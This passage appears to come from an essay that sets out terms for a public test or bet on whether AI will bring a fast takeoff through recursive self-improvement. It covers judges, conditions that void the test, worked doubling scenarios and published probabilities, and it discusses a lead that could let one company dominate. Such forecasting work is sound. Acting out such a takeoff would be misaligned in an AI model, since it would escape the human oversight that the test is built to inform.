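| Judges | METR takes the measurements at the three leading companies, including on unreleased models. Supporters and gradualists each choose one judge, and those two choose a third. Either side may appeal once, but only about how the judges applied the terms. |
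| Void if | A government, or an agreement between companies, restricts AI research for more than 30 days; a war or disaster cuts the leader's computing power by a quarter; a company withholds the figures; or someone leaks the sealed tests. |

The second part of the trigger is meant to catch bottlenecks that a list of tasks can hide, because progress would drop if the projects still depended on people. The judges can check both parts without knowing whether progress has exploded.

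For this test, software efficiency means how little computation the company needs to train a model that reaches a fixed score on sealed tests. A model that takes less computation to train is not necessarily more capable, so a result counts in favor of fast takeoff only if AI also solves the research problems.

Eth and Davidson's model shows how the terms would work if the number of chips stayed the same.

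| *r* | First doubling | What happens within twelve months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | One month | Ten doublings in about six months, with the second five taking 0.56 times as long as the first five | For fast takeoff, if AI also solves the research problems |
| 0.7 | One month | Five doublings, each slower than the last | Against fast takeoff |
| 1.2 | Six months | Two doublings, the second slightly faster | Undecided |

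In the last case, AI is speeding up its own progress, but ten doublings would take about three years. Supporters who expect a takeoff that long should ask for a longer period before the test begins.

Companies will keep adding chips. Suppose better software alone would keep progress steady at one doubling a month, but the company's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and research speeds up in proportion. The second five doublings would then take about three-quarters as long as the first five. Because the limit is two-thirds, this speedup would not count as recursive self-improvement.

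The lead should be scored separately because a race can stay fairly close even when takeoff is abrupt. Suppose *r* is 1.2 at two companies and each needs one month for its first doubling. If one starts two months before the other, its lead grows from about two doublings to four and a half by the time it has completed ten doublings. If it starts only one month earlier, its lead grows from one doubling to about two and a half, and the result is undecided. A lead of four doublings, or sixteen times the efficiency, would be an early sign that a company could dominate the rest, though not proof, and outsiders could measure it early enough for the result to matter.

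A government-imposed slowdown would void the test, since no version of fast takeoff implies that research will speed up while the law forbids it to. Slow experiments, high costs or an ordinary shortage of chips would not void it, because gradualists expect such things to slow AI down. If supporters of fast takeoff could void the test for those reasons, they would never lose.

Governments are most likely to restrict AI development when progress looks frightening. If the judges threw out every test interrupted by a restriction, they might lose those in which a takeoff had begun. They should therefore publish all measurements made before the restriction, marked as incomplete.

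Both sides should also publish their probabilities before the test starts, on the assumption that a company meets the trigger and nothing voids the test. These are illustrative figures for the speed of takeoff:

| Result | Supporter | Gradualist | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 in the supporter's favour |
| Against | 15% | 65% | About 4 to 1 in the gradualist's favour |
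| Undecided | 25% | 25% | None |

The 2030 deadline limits how long the test can remain pending, but if the test lapses, that won't show who is right about speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so a gradualist may well expect it to lapse. The public record should still include the failed forecast of any supporter who expected the trigger by 2028. Supporters could then propose a new test with a later deadline, provided they published the old terms beside it so that readers could see how many times they had already been asked to wait.
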